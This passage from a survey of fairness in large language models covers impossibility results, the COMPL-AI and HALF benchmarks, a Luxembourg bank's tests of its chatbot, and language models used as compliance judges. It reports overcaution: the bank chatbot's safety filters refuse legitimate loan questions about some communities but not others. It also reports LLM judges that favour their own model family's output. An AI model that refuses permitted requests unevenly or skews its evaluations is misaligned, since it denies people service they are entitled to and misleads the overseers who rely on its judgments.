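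The descriptive questions are the more persuasive half of the proposal because someone can check the answers. They still need maintenance, since the legal set reflects US law at the end of 2024 and rests on 66 scenarios that the researchers reworded about 15 times each. The normative questions are easier to dispute. One set concerns whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans into an occupation, and where Black workers are under-represented, only "Black" counts as correct. Many Americans would disagree, and a federal agency bound by the 2025 order on ideological neutrality might see that answer as the kind of built-in judgment the order forbids. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values. They advise against averaging the eight sets and let each user choose the relevant ones.

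When Wang and colleagues told models to pay more attention to group differences, the models' DiffAware scores rose but their CtxtAware scores fell, because the models also began to distinguish between groups that they should have treated the same.

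## Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

The measures described so far test a model on particular words, questions or tasks. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no large language model can be fair across all the ways people use it. Older impossibility results showed only that certain fairness criteria conflict with one another. Anthis and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model cannot meet even one criterion, and that better data or measurement would not change that. Their argument has five premises, some much stronger than others.

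### Protected characteristics in the training text

A bank can achieve fairness through unawareness by deleting the "sex" column from its loan records. This is harder with a language model, which learns from prose where such information is often part of the meaning. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" leaves the reader unable to work out that Alice probably went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Models can also infer information that a text leaves out. Anthis and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT, Claude and other models easily guessed personal characteristics from people's Reddit profiles.

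An employer could still remove names and pronouns from CVs before the model reads them. This would formally satisfy the criterion, but an example in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) suggests why it may achieve little. In a version adapted to CVs, half of the men and half of the women speak French, and half of each hold a driving licence, so neither fact alone reveals anyone's sex. But every man has both attributes or neither, and every woman has exactly one, so the two facts together identify everyone's sex. An employer who checks the details of a CV one at a time will therefore miss some of what a model can infer.

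The premise is sound but matters little, because unawareness was already a poor test of fairness for the hypothetical car insurer. A language model that fails the unawareness test might still meet a better criterion.

### Fairness to the people who produce content

Researchers who study search engines also ask whether a system is fair to the producers of content, usually by comparing how much exposure each gets. If a user asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, fairness could mean that comparable shops get comparable exposure. If the user asks how people roast coffee beans, the chatbot can answer from what it has learned without sending anyone to a website. Every website then gets no exposure, so a simple measure of equal exposure gives a perfect score even though all the producers have lost their readers. Anthis and colleagues suggest treating the company behind the model as another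 party, one that takes value from the producers.

Websites' loss of exposure to chatbots comes more from product design than from a limit of language models, because a chatbot that links to its sources can distribute exposure among them again. The loss also has little to do with discrimination law, since a website seldom loses visitors to a chatbot because of its owner's race or sex.

### No fixed population

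Group criteria compare rates across groups, so someone has to decide which population to use. A bank can use its own applicants, but a language model has no obvious population, because its training text is not a table of people and the same model may assess loan applications in one country and CVs in another. Anthis and colleagues rely on Lechner and colleagues, who proved their results for a simplified setting with two groups, yes-or-no decisions, and a true label for each person, such as qualified or unqualified. In this setting, a regulator or data curator fixes a representation, the form in which later users see each person's data. In the strictest sense, the representation is fair only if every classifier anyone could build on it is fair, including one built by a user who wants to discriminate.

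Lechner and colleagues' simplest result is that any decision rule that does not give everyone the same answer will violate demographic parity in some population, with the two groups' selection rates differing by more than 90 percentage points. Suppose a rule invites only applicants with at least five years' experience. In a pool where all the men have six years and all the women have two, it invites every man and no women. The paper also proves a similar result for equalized odds, except that a rule that is always correct satisfies that criterion in every population.

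Their main theorem keeps the population the same and changes the task. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups could apply for an accounting job or a sales job:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified for accounting | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified for sales | 50 | 50 |
| Qualified for both | 40 | 15 |

If the data are detailed enough to identify the good accountants, a malicious recruiter can fill the sales job with accountants. That would accept 80% of the qualified salespeople in group 0 and 30% in group 1. According to the theorem, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on two different tasks and also rule out every such misuse, unless both tasks have equal success rates in the two groups. (The theorem overlooks one trivial exception, a pair of tasks with exactly opposite answers, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will default.)

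These results rule out a guarantee of fairness for every user and every population. They are weaker evidence about language models in particular, because the parity result applies equally to a one-line rule about years of experience. Lechner and colleagues accept that the designer of a representation can achieve parity if they know the population. The main theorem also assumes a malicious user. A recruiter who wants to be fair can use detailed data to pick the right people for each job, and a perfectly accurate choice satisfies equalized odds. Lechner and colleagues prove that extra information never removes a fair option for such a user.

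Anthis and colleagues extend the premise to individual and counterfactual fairness, because nobody has a similarity measure or a causal model that fits every task.

### Information that one task needs and another must ignore

A lender may want a model that knows nothing about an applicant's gender, but the same model may have to edit an email about a conflict between men and women at work, or advise a doctor whose patient is pregnant. Anthis and colleagues conclude that a developer who removed every sensitive characteristic would leave the model with little information for any task. To avoid this, the developer would have to alter the model "with surgical precision" for each task, which current methods cannot do. They note that even removing gender from word embeddings mostly hid the bias instead of eliminating it.

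Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give this conflict a mathematical form. They extend the clash between demographic parity and equalized odds from screeners to the data themselves: unless the groups have equal shares of qualified people, no data can satisfy both criteria exactly and still reveal who is qualified. Approximate fairness is possible, at a price. For a yes-or-no decision, the bound in each group is:

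|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p₀ − p₁|

TPR and FPR are the shares of qualified and unqualified people the system accepts, so their difference measures how well it tells the two apart. The gap in selection rates between the groups is ε, the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR is ρ, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of qualified people in each group. The odds screener described earlier accepted 60% of qualified and 10% of unqualified people in both groups, a difference of 0.5. Its selection rates were 40% and 25%, so ε is 0.15 and ρ is zero. With 60% and 30% of the groups qualified, the bound is 0.15/0.3, or 0.5, which the screener already reaches. The employer therefore cannot increase the difference without accepting a larger gap in selection rates, TPR or FPR. Since p₀ and p₁ vary from job to job, so does the extent to which fairness limits a system's ability to tell qualified from unqualified people,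 and nobody can calculate that limit for a model in general.

A deployer can correct a model's answers for one use, so the developer does not have to remove information about sensitive attributes from the model itself. *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) describes a method that changes the sensitive attributes in a text, compares the model's answers to the different versions and corrects the unfair ones. When Llama 3 was used to predict whether offenders would reoffend, the method improved fairness between racial groups by up to 27 percentage points. The method does not change the model's parameters, so correcting these predictions would not stop the model from using a patient's sex in a medical answer.

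### Fair parts in an unfair system

Companies often combine models, for instance by letting one summarise CVs and another rank the summaries. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove that systems built from fair parts can be unfair. In one of their examples, restated here for jobs, everyone applies to two employers that use the same screening program:

| | Invited by one employer | Invited by at least one of two |
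|---|---|---|
| Group 0, all moderately qualified | 75% | 93.75% |
| Group 1, highly qualified half | 100% | 100% |
| Group 1, less qualified half | 50% | 75% |
| Group 1, average | 75% | 87.5% |

Each employer satisfies demographic parity, but the two together do not. Dwork and Ilvento regard this failure as partly technical, because the second application brings individual applicants' chances closer together.

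The harm can be easier to see within a single company. Suppose two models each accept 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and the employer interviews only the people both accept. If the models agree on all 50 men but only 20 of the women, the impact ratio is 0.4, although each model alone has a perfect ratio of 1.

Dwork and Ilvento also show how to combine some systems fairly. A grocery company that outbids an employer for women's attention can keep a job advertisement from women, even if the employer bids equally for everyone. If the website first chooses at random which advertiser may bid, before either sees the user, both advertisers' fair rules stay fair, though fewer people see an advertisement. Because fair parts can form an unfair whole, testing the parts does not settle whether the whole is fair, but an auditor can still test the whole by comparing who gets interviews. The problem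 also affects ordinary classifiers, so it is not specific to general-purpose models, though companies do build many systems on them.

### What the argument proves

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their analysis mathematically. The proofs they draw on, by Lechner and colleagues and by Dwork and Ilvento, show that fairness can fail in some population or some combination of systems. Beyond these proofs, they argue that there are too many populations, uses and characteristics for a model to be fair across all of them.

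The number of checks does grow quickly. Ten uses in five countries, with seven characteristics tested alone and in every combination, would require 6,350 checks. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) also repeats its prompts, because a model may answer the same question differently the next time. This much testing is a lot of work, but it is possible, and a company can start with the uses that affect people most. Anthis and colleagues alternate between "impossible" and "intractable", and they leave open how far a model could partly satisfy a criterion.

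Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that nobody can certify a model as fair without specifying what it is for. In later formal work that also supports this conclusion, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of criteria certifies fairness, because if two groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will reveal a difference. Their proof treats every difference between groups as potentially unfair, including many that nobody would object to. They recommend choosing criteria deliberately for each application.

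Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves a result that covers any kind of cost, including errors in generated text. If even the best possible system makes mistakes about one group, equal error rates require the overall rate to be at least as high as that group's. For example, if the lowest achievable error rate is 10% for a fifth of users and 2% for everyone else, the average is 3.6%. Equalizing the rates would raise the average to at least 10%, because the system would have to serve the majority worse. Another of Than's theorems is less persuasive. It shows that any learning method will face some task on which the ratio between two groups' costs averages at least one quarter, but perfect equality is a ratio of one, which this bound allows.

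*Fair Representation* (2021) describes data representations that guarantee approximate fairness on several group measures for tasks not known in advance. The guarantee can be exact only when the groups' underlying rates are equal.

### Judging each use

If no one can guarantee that a model will be fair in every use, the obvious alternative is to assess each use separately. Most of the law already works this way, including disparate impact claims and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, though China's test of generated content is not tied to a particular use.

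Experiments support this approach. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) used three measures of bias to compare abstract tests of gender stereotypes about occupations with three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. Of the three sizes of Llama 2 tested, the middle one was the least biased on all three measures in the abstract tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected from picking a model at random. Results from the realistic tasks also agreed little with one another. The models are now old, and the study covers only one kind of bias.

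Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, found similar reversals with eight newer models in nine areas of use. Their scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores fairer:

| | Medical questions | Education |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA 3B | 0.18 | 0.87 |

The medical test compares accuracy across patients' gender and ethnicity, while the education test checks for bias in how a model ranks material for different students. The order of the three models in one column is the reverse of their order in the other, so a hospital and a school that both wanted the fairest model would choose different ones. Low scores can also result from refusals rather than prejudice. On a mental health test, LLaMA 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts, and the empty answers lowered its score.

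Even a single use may be too broad a category. *mFARM* (2025), on clinical decisions, reports that a model's fairness can change drastically with the amount of patient information it receives. Measured bias can also depend on technical settings. *Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and can fill in several words at once. It tested three models on an open-ended version of BBQ under 24 combinations of settings, such as how many words the model fills in per step. Every model's bias score varied by more than 40%, and the ranking of the models changed. Training against bias lowered the scores on average, but they still varied with the settings. Some of the variation is hard to interpret, because at high speeds one model often failed to give its answer in the required form. Still, a company that speeds up such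 a model after testing it may need to test it again.

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose that rules for general-purpose models prescribe what each company must do, rather than fair outcomes such as a minimum impact ratio. Providers would study how their development choices affect fairness later, and disclose whom they supply. Deployers, who are closer to the people affected, would disclose information about their users and evaluate the system in its setting. Work by both is needed because, for example, a provider of speech recognition software can find that it makes more mistakes with speakers of African American English, but only someone who studies a court that uses the software can find out whether the faulty transcripts affect judgments.

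This division of work suits the evidence better than a single certificate, but it does not cover uses that probably nobody has evaluated, such as a recruiter pasting 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot. Raman and colleagues also concede that disclosure may not prevent any harm if the people harmed have no means of redress. Testing the model by itself is still useful for finding faults that matter in almost every use. A model that completes "Muslims are" with an insult is unsuitable for most purposes, however well it scores in any one of them.

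### Asking the model to be fair

Anthis and colleagues raise the most ambitious reply to their own argument. Because language models follow instructions, a sufficiently capable one might eventually obey a general command to apply whatever standard of fairness suits the context. They cite a 2023 study in which simply telling models to avoid harmful outputs produced impressive results on bias benchmarks. But they warn that a model used to enforce fairness could reinforce its own blind spots.

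So far the evidence is mixed. In older models, Wang and colleagues' instructions improved one kind of judgment but worsened another. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) examines using language models to reduce bias in decisions based on tabular data, and advises against treating them as a general replacement for older methods. Their performance depended heavily on the test conditions, and results from artificially balanced data could be misleading. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes a method that adjusts a model's predictions afterwards to guarantee fairness for many groups, but lists context-dependent fairness as an open problem.

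Greater capability would help with some of this, since a better model may recognise that a person's sex matters to a diagnosis but not to a loan. But an instruction to be fair does not specify whether to prefer demographic parity or equalized odds, so that choice has to come from the employer or the law. A model that reads one CV at a time also cannot ensure demographic parity, however capable it is, because demographic parity is a property of the whole pool of applicants. A model that sees every application and knows each applicant's group could ensure it. For equalized odds, the model would also need to know who is qualified, which is what the employer is using it to find out.

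## Turning legal duties into benchmarks and disclosures

A company that must look for bias in a language model still has to decide which tests to run and what results are good enough. Some researchers translate the AI Act into benchmarks that score each model. Others want companies to disclose how they build and use their models, and would leave much of the testing to people who know how the model will be used in a particular case.

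### From the AI Act to a score

The first full translation of the Act into tests for language models is COMPL-AI, by a team from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. The team starts from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, one of which covers diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.
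2. Under each principle, it collects the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, general-purpose models and models with systemic risk, because a language model can fall into any of these categories.
3. It restates them as 18 technical requirements, in terms that machine-learning researchers already use.
4. It attaches benchmarks to 12 of the 18. Some of the others, such as explainability, have no accepted test, and some call for a written description instead.
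5. It converts every benchmark result to a number from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and takes simple averages for each technical requirement, then for each principle, then overall. The averages give every requirement equal weight because the Act does not rank them.

According to the preamble, AI systems should avoid "discriminatory impacts and unfair biases that are prohibited by Union or national law". Guldimann and colleagues split this phrase in two. They take "unfair biases" to be about how a model represents groups, and "discriminatory impacts" to be about how it treats people in a concrete application. This is roughly the distinction between representational and allocative harm. Three benchmarks measure unfair biases:

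- RedditBias compares the probabilities a model gives to two statements that differ only in the group they mention, such as "white people earn little" and "black people earn little". The score is 1 minus the average size of the difference, measured in standard deviations.
- BBQ, the question-answering test described earlier, contributes 1 minus its bias score.
- BOLD gives the model the beginning of a Wikipedia text to complete, and compares the toxicity, sentiment and gendered wording of the results across groups. The score is 1 minus the average inequality.

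Two benchmarks measure discriminatory impacts. In the income test, the model reads ten or more facts about a person and predicts whether that person earns more than a certain amount a year. The testers then compare its predictions for men and women:

score = 1 − (demographic parity gap + equalized odds gap) / 2

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the shares of men and women whom the model places in the higher income bracket. The equalized odds gap is the difference in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger. If the two gaps are 0.10 and 0.14, the score is 0.88.

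In the recommendation test, testers ask the model for 20 films, first for a user with no stated characteristics and then for users with one stated characteristic, such as their religion. They compare each later list with the first by dividing the number of films on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists with 10 films in common contain 30 different films, so they score 10/30, or 0.33. For each of eight characteristics, the testers take the score of the group whose list differs most from the neutral user's, then average the eight scores.

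### The results for twelve models

Guldimann and colleagues ran the suite on twelve models that were current in early 2024. On the non-discrimination principle, the scores ran from 0.58 to 0.68. These five models include the three with the highest score:

| | RedditBias | BBQ | BOLD | Income | Recommendations | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | not run | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
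| Claude 3 Opus | not run | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Yi-34B | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

The models are now several generations old, but their scores still show how averaging can hide large differences between test results. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.68 is the average of 0.86 for bias and 0.50 for fairness, and the 0.50 is the average of a good result on income and a very poor one on films. None of its four test results is close to 0.68. Mistral-7B has a perfect score on one fairness test and almost the lowest possible score on the other, but its average of 0.51 is similar to Claude 3 Opus's.

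A missing test can also change the ranking. RedditBias needs the probability a model assigns to a whole sentence, and the team could not run it on the closed models. The suite leaves missing tests out of a model's average, which helped GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus because RedditBias was hard, with the nine open models averaging only 0.61. If the suite had averaged only the four tests that all twelve models took, Llama 2-70B would have led with 0.73, while GPT-4 Turbo would have stayed at 0.68.

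Non-discrimination counts for one fifth of the overall score because one of the six principles, human oversight, has no tests. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.84 overall. If it had scored zero on non-discrimination and the same on everything else, it would still have scored 0.70, only slightly less than the 0.72 of the two lowest-ranked models.

### What the scores say about the law

The preamble's phrase covers only biases that the law already prohibits, whereas the benchmarks include any difference they can measure. This may be unavoidable in a general test, since whether a difference is unlawful depends on the setting. But it means that a benchmark score is not evidence of either compliance or a legal violation.

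The recommendation test shows the problem most clearly. Direct discrimination requires less favourable treatment, but different film recommendations are not necessarily worse. One of the eight characteristics is occupation, which EU discrimination law does not protect. The formula also does not account for differences that any change of wording might cause. A model might replace half the list if the user mentioned a love of cooking, and without a comparison to neutral changes like this, nobody can tell how much of GPT-4 Turbo's low score is due to religion or race. Eloundou and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in ChatGPT by subtracting the differences that went against the stereotype.

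The income test is closer to a decision the law covers, because a bank might estimate an applicant's income before it lends. But the data come from a US census of the 1990s. A model whose predictions depend on sex in American records may well do the same with European ones, so a poor result is a useful warning. A good result is less informative, because jobs, wages and the gap between men and women vary by country. European courts also decide case by case whom to compare, and the test compares only men and women, not ethnic or age groups.

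Another problem is that its formula averages equalized odds and demographic parity, which conflict when groups differ. Suppose 30% of the men and 10% of the women in the data are in the higher bracket. A model that gets every answer right has an equalized odds gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 0.20, so it scores 0.90, while a model that places everyone in the lower bracket scores 1.00. Guldimann and colleagues leave accuracy out of the score because other parts of their suite measure what a model can do. But those parts use different questions, so they would not show that a model had given everyone the same answer here.

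The Act's clearest duty is in Article 10, which requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias. COMPL-AI includes a test that measures how toxic a dataset's sentences are and how the tone around words such as "black" or "female" varies between groups. Guldimann and colleagues could not run it on any of the twelve models because they had no access to the training data. They concluded that no popular model complied even with the Act's non-technical requirements, mainly because providers disclosed too little.

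Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They describe COMPL-AI as "not an official auditing software" and explain that, without agreed standards, they cannot use a score to say whether a model complies. A score of 0.68 therefore ranks a model against others on these tests but has no legal meaning of its own.

### Later versions and improvised pass marks

The developers have since begun to rebuild the suite. A project page for the second version, *COMPL-AI* by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, no longer lists RedditBias but keeps the other four tests of bias and fairness. The developers warn there that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark, because the new version evaluates several benchmarks differently. Soon after the original leaderboard launched in October 2024, it gained results for Google's Gemini, according to the update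 history of LatticeFlow's *compl-ai-board*. LatticeFlow AI later announced that some of the smaller models from China's DeepSeek did well on toxicity but fell short on bias. The company sells products for testing AI, so it benefits when buyers worry about such gaps.

One aim of the new version is to replace tests that have become too easy, as BBQ has for the leading models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.96 for accuracy on BBQ in the Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). The same model scored 0.39 for fairness on a different set of tests, reported in the Institute's *TrustLLM Benchmark* (2025). Because the Act lets providers choose their own metrics, a provider could truthfully document either number.

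Some companies have set their own pass marks because they have to approve or reject models. At the French bank BNP Paribas, staff use a dashboard built on COMPL-AI's requirements. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) explain in *VERA* that engineers used to run the tests and bring a summary slide to managers, who could not question the numbers. When one reviewer asked which tests had produced a score of 0.50, somebody had to search a 209-line log to find ten answers. Reviewers can now open a score in the dashboard to see the tests and a sample of the model's answers.

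The dashboard sorts results into bands with cut-offs at 0.40 and 0.70, which Quériaux and colleagues describe as policy choices rather than properties of the Act. GPT-4 Turbo's old results would have put it in the top band for bias and the middle band for fairness. A bank that used a lower cut-off of 0.55 would have failed the same model on fairness, and the Act provides no basis for choosing one figure over the other.

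The dashboard's headline score combines resistance to cyberattacks (35%), toxicity (25%), privacy (20%) and robustness (20%). It leaves out discrimination, so a model's fairness could fall sharply without changing the score. Reviewers can see the fairness score in the table below the headline score, and the bank can change the weights. In a small trial, ten people took an average of 30 seconds to find facts about a test run with the dashboard and 56 seconds with the raw files. But most were research staff, not the compliance reviewers the tool is for, and everyone used the two methods in the same order. The trial also showed that combining several tests into one score made it harder for readers to see how much the tests covered.

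Other organisations grade models more publicly. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* presents an index, based partly on the Act, that gives a B for overall scores of 65 to 79 and a D for scores below 50. DeepSeek V4 Pro gets a B with 70 points, although it scores 49 on one component, which would be a D on its own. Nachez (2026), in *With LARA, the regulatory risk of LLMs becomes an audit artifact*, reports on a benchmark that sets a threshold for compliance with the Act and EU data protection law. None of the twelve models tested passed it. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, complied in about 54% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10%. No regulator has adopted these thresholds, so a failing grade is the publisher's opinion about the law.

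A narrower benchmark avoids some of these problems. *Responsible AI Bench*, from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, prompts models to write job descriptions with criteria that would violate the country's guidelines on fair employment. The test applies a specific local rule to a task that employers give to chatbots, and a lawyer can check an individual answer against that rule. It cannot replace a broader set of tests, because it would not detect a model that writes lawful job advertisements but weaker reference letters for women.

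### Disclosure by providers and testing by deployers

Raman and colleagues divide the work between providers and deployers according to what each can foresee. A provider cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Even for known uses, researchers understand little about how development choices, such as which data to train on, affect fairness later. They therefore reject the common view that a provider can ensure fairness by curating its dataset or removing every disparity in advance.

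Instead, providers would study these effects, or at least release enough information for outside researchers to do so, and would disclose who their customers are. Raman and colleagues count anyone who makes a model available for general use as a provider. This includes platforms such as Hugging Face that host other people's models, because the platform may be the only party that knows who has downloaded a copy.

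Deployers' disclosures would include how the system adapts its answers to its users. Their evaluations would cover three levels of fairness, which the example of CV summaries can illustrate:

- At the model level, an employer would check whether summaries leave out recent training more often for older applicants.
- At the system level, it would check whether recruiters who read these summaries interview fewer older people.
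- At the society level, the question is whether many employers using similar tools are keeping the same people out of work.

An employer can answer the first two questions with its own records, which the provider does not have. No single employer can answer the third, but a list of the provider's customers would help. If researchers knew that forty recruitment firms used the same model, they could look for people whom all forty had rejected.

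The argument that providers cannot foresee every use of a model is convincing for the rarer uses but weaker for the common ones. A chatbot provider can easily predict that people will use it to write reference letters and screen CVs, and OpenAI's study of users' names shows that a provider can test such uses itself, with far more data than any customer has. Limited foresight is a good reason not to demand a guarantee for every use, but a provider should still test the uses it knows about.

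Raman and colleagues cite cases in which publicity alone led to change. Some police forces, for example, suspended predictive systems after audits revealed racial disparities. They also warn that transparency can do harm if it exposes sensitive information. A deployer that compares age or ethnic groups must know who belongs to each. Smaller companies may find the work too expensive, so Raman and colleagues want the rules to spare those with fewer resources.

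Experience with the EU's existing disclosure rules suggests that some companies will not comply promptly. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to their models, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Five days after those powers took effect, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 public summaries of training content, which the AI Act requires, and estimated that 20 more were missing. Even a complete set would cover only part of what Raman and colleagues ask for, because the summaries do not describe customers or the effects of design choices.

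### A bank tests its chatbot

A project at Banque Internationale à Luxembourg (BIL) is an example of testing by a deployer. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) tested Berry, a chatbot that answers the bank's customers, for bias. MARLA stands for the five stages of their method: map, assess, report, learn and adapt. The bank serves customers in at least three languages and wanted to know whether they all received the same quality of service.

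To map the requirements, Buscemi and colleagues first studied the system with the bank's technical staff and then held a workshop with its customer service team. The participants listed the kinds of enquiry customers make, such as questions about credit cards or loans, and the groups whose treatment might differ. They began with seven categories, including country of origin, and ended with eleven. The researchers conclude that neither the legal text nor the technical literature would have supplied the full list, because some relevant categories are apparent only to people who talk to customers every day.

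The customer service team then sketched more than a hundred test cases in English, French and German. The researchers had to adapt their testing software to process Berry's conversational answers. They ran the cases in batches, which produced thousands of individual tests, and wrote a report on each of the eleven categories. These cases reflect what customers actually ask, so they are more relevant to a bank than COMPL-AI's tests on film recommendations and American incomes.

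The tests found no overt discrimination, which Buscemi and colleagues attribute to the chatbot's safety filters. But the filters treated groups differently. The chatbot, Berry, sometimes rejected a request as inappropriate when it mentioned one community, but answered a request with much the same meaning about another. A test that checks only for offensive content would count the refusal as a success, even though the customer got no answer about the loan.

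Refusals can distort a bias measurement in either direction. In Mekky and colleagues' mental health test, a model's empty answers lowered its fairness score, whereas in a search for hostile content they would raise it. An overall limit on refusals can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses 1% of harmless questions that mention one community and 9% of those that mention another. With equal numbers of each, the average is 5%, which would meet the limit suggested in the Chinese standard. Testers therefore have to compare refusal rates between groups. Buscemi and colleagues recommend that bias tests treat the behaviour of safety filters as a separate dimension.

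BIL decided to make the chatbot reject fewer legitimate requests while keeping its protection against harmful ones. Buscemi and colleagues write that the bank addressed the inconsistencies, but they give no refusal rates from before or after the change, so readers cannot judge how large the problem was or how much of it remains. They also say the pilot cannot show whether their five stages led to a better result than another method would have, because they did not test one for comparison.

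The AI Act did not require the bank to report its findings, because it reserves formal reporting for serious incidents and for monitoring after a system is on the market. Inconsistent refusals to answer questions about credit cards would be unlikely to qualify. Other banks with similar filters may therefore have the same fault without knowing it. Buscemi and colleagues hope that a common format for such findings would let companies learn from one another, although a bank has reason not to publicise its chatbot's faults.

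In another pilot, with an Italian start-up, the researchers reported how well a system resisted manipulation with and without its safety filters. The same format would suit bias tests, because it separates the model's own tendencies from what the filter blocks. The start-up had to pay to run the model during the tests, which limited how much testing it could do. A small deployer that followed Raman and colleagues' advice would face the same expense.

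### Language models as judges of compliance

Someone has to read the documents that this testing produces. Assessing one AI system's compliance can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500, according to estimates cited in *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026). Marino, Hunter and colleagues tested whether language models could do part of the work.

Real technical documentation is usually confidential, so Marino and colleagues had a language model write 120 excerpts of documentation for invented high-risk systems, including tools for hiring, dismissal and credit scoring. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the AI Act, among them Article 10. They told the model to make a third of the excerpts compliant and to include a particular violation in each of the others. Six people with legal training then rated how likely the excerpts were to comply, from 1 (very unlikely)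 to 5 (very likely), with three people rating each excerpt.

The lawyers' agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, which Marino and colleagues call moderate. They disagreed most about Article 10, on data, and Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, the two articles that deal most directly with bias. One lawyer gave an excerpt about credit scoring a 1, while the other two gave it a 5. If lawyers can reach opposite conclusions about the same excerpt, a provider cannot be sure its documentation will satisfy a regulator.

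Ten language models scored the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's scores with the median of the three lawyers' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with an agreement of 0.863, and was within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. GPT-5 reached 0.849. The weakest model, o3 mini, reached 0.624 and was far too lenient. It scored higher than the lawyers in 54.2% of cases and lower in only 1.7%. When the researchers told another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less well with the lawyers overall.

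Gemini's 0.863 does not show that it judges better than a lawyer. The lawyers' figure compares individuals with one another, while each model's figure compares the model with a median, which smooths out individual quirks, and the two statistics are calculated differently. Violations that a language model planted on instruction may also be easier to spot than those in a real company's files. A judge that reads only documentation cannot verify it. If a provider wrote that its CV tool treats women and men alike, the judge would have no CVs to test that claim. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could also tailor their documents to get favourable ratings from an automated judge.

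A system that passes an assessment may later change its behaviour because its users or the underlying model have changed. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, calls it a "compliance fiction" to assume that a system found compliant once will remain so. Dussert's open-source program, GOVLLM, instead has a panel of language models assess a system's answers while it is in use. Each judge scores an answer on several criteria, such as data protection, and the program combines the scores:

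S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores from 0 to 1 on the n criteria, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. Each criterion also has a minimum score. If a model scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three equally weighted criteria, its average is 0.67, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's score for non-discrimination in COMPL-AI. But if the minimum for each criterion is 0.5, the program stops using the model, whatever its average. This rule prevents a good result on one duty from making up for a failure on another, though someone still has to choose the minimums.

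When the judges disagree by more than a set amount, the program refers the answer to a person. Dussert treats disagreement as a sign that the rule itself is unclear, which fits the lawyers' split over Article 10. But judges with the same blind spot will agree with one another, so no person will see the answer. Dussert leaves an empirical test of the disagreement signal to future work.

Dussert tested the judges individually on 49 prompts and answers labelled in advance. The judges were four small models that can run on a laptop, so a company can keep its customers' data in-house. They agreed with the labels between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and no model was best on every criterion. Changing the order of the questions on the judges' checklist reduced agreement by up to 25 percentage points. If the best rate held in practice, the monitor would misjudge about 3,100 of every 10,000 answers,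 too many for a person to find and correct. Larger models might do better, but using them through an outside provider means sending that provider customers' conversations.

Judges can also be biased. Dussert cites a 2025 study in which language models that evaluated job applications favoured those written by a model from their own family. A provider that used its own model to monitor its chatbot might therefore get flattering results. Even an impartial judge that assessed one answer at a time would miss differences that appear only across many answers, as China's test of generated content does.

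## Auditing models that screen people

In a correspondence audit, auditors submit applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name, and compare the outcomes. This comes closer to legal proof than a benchmark does, because it tests a decision that discrimination law covers and gives each applicant a comparator.

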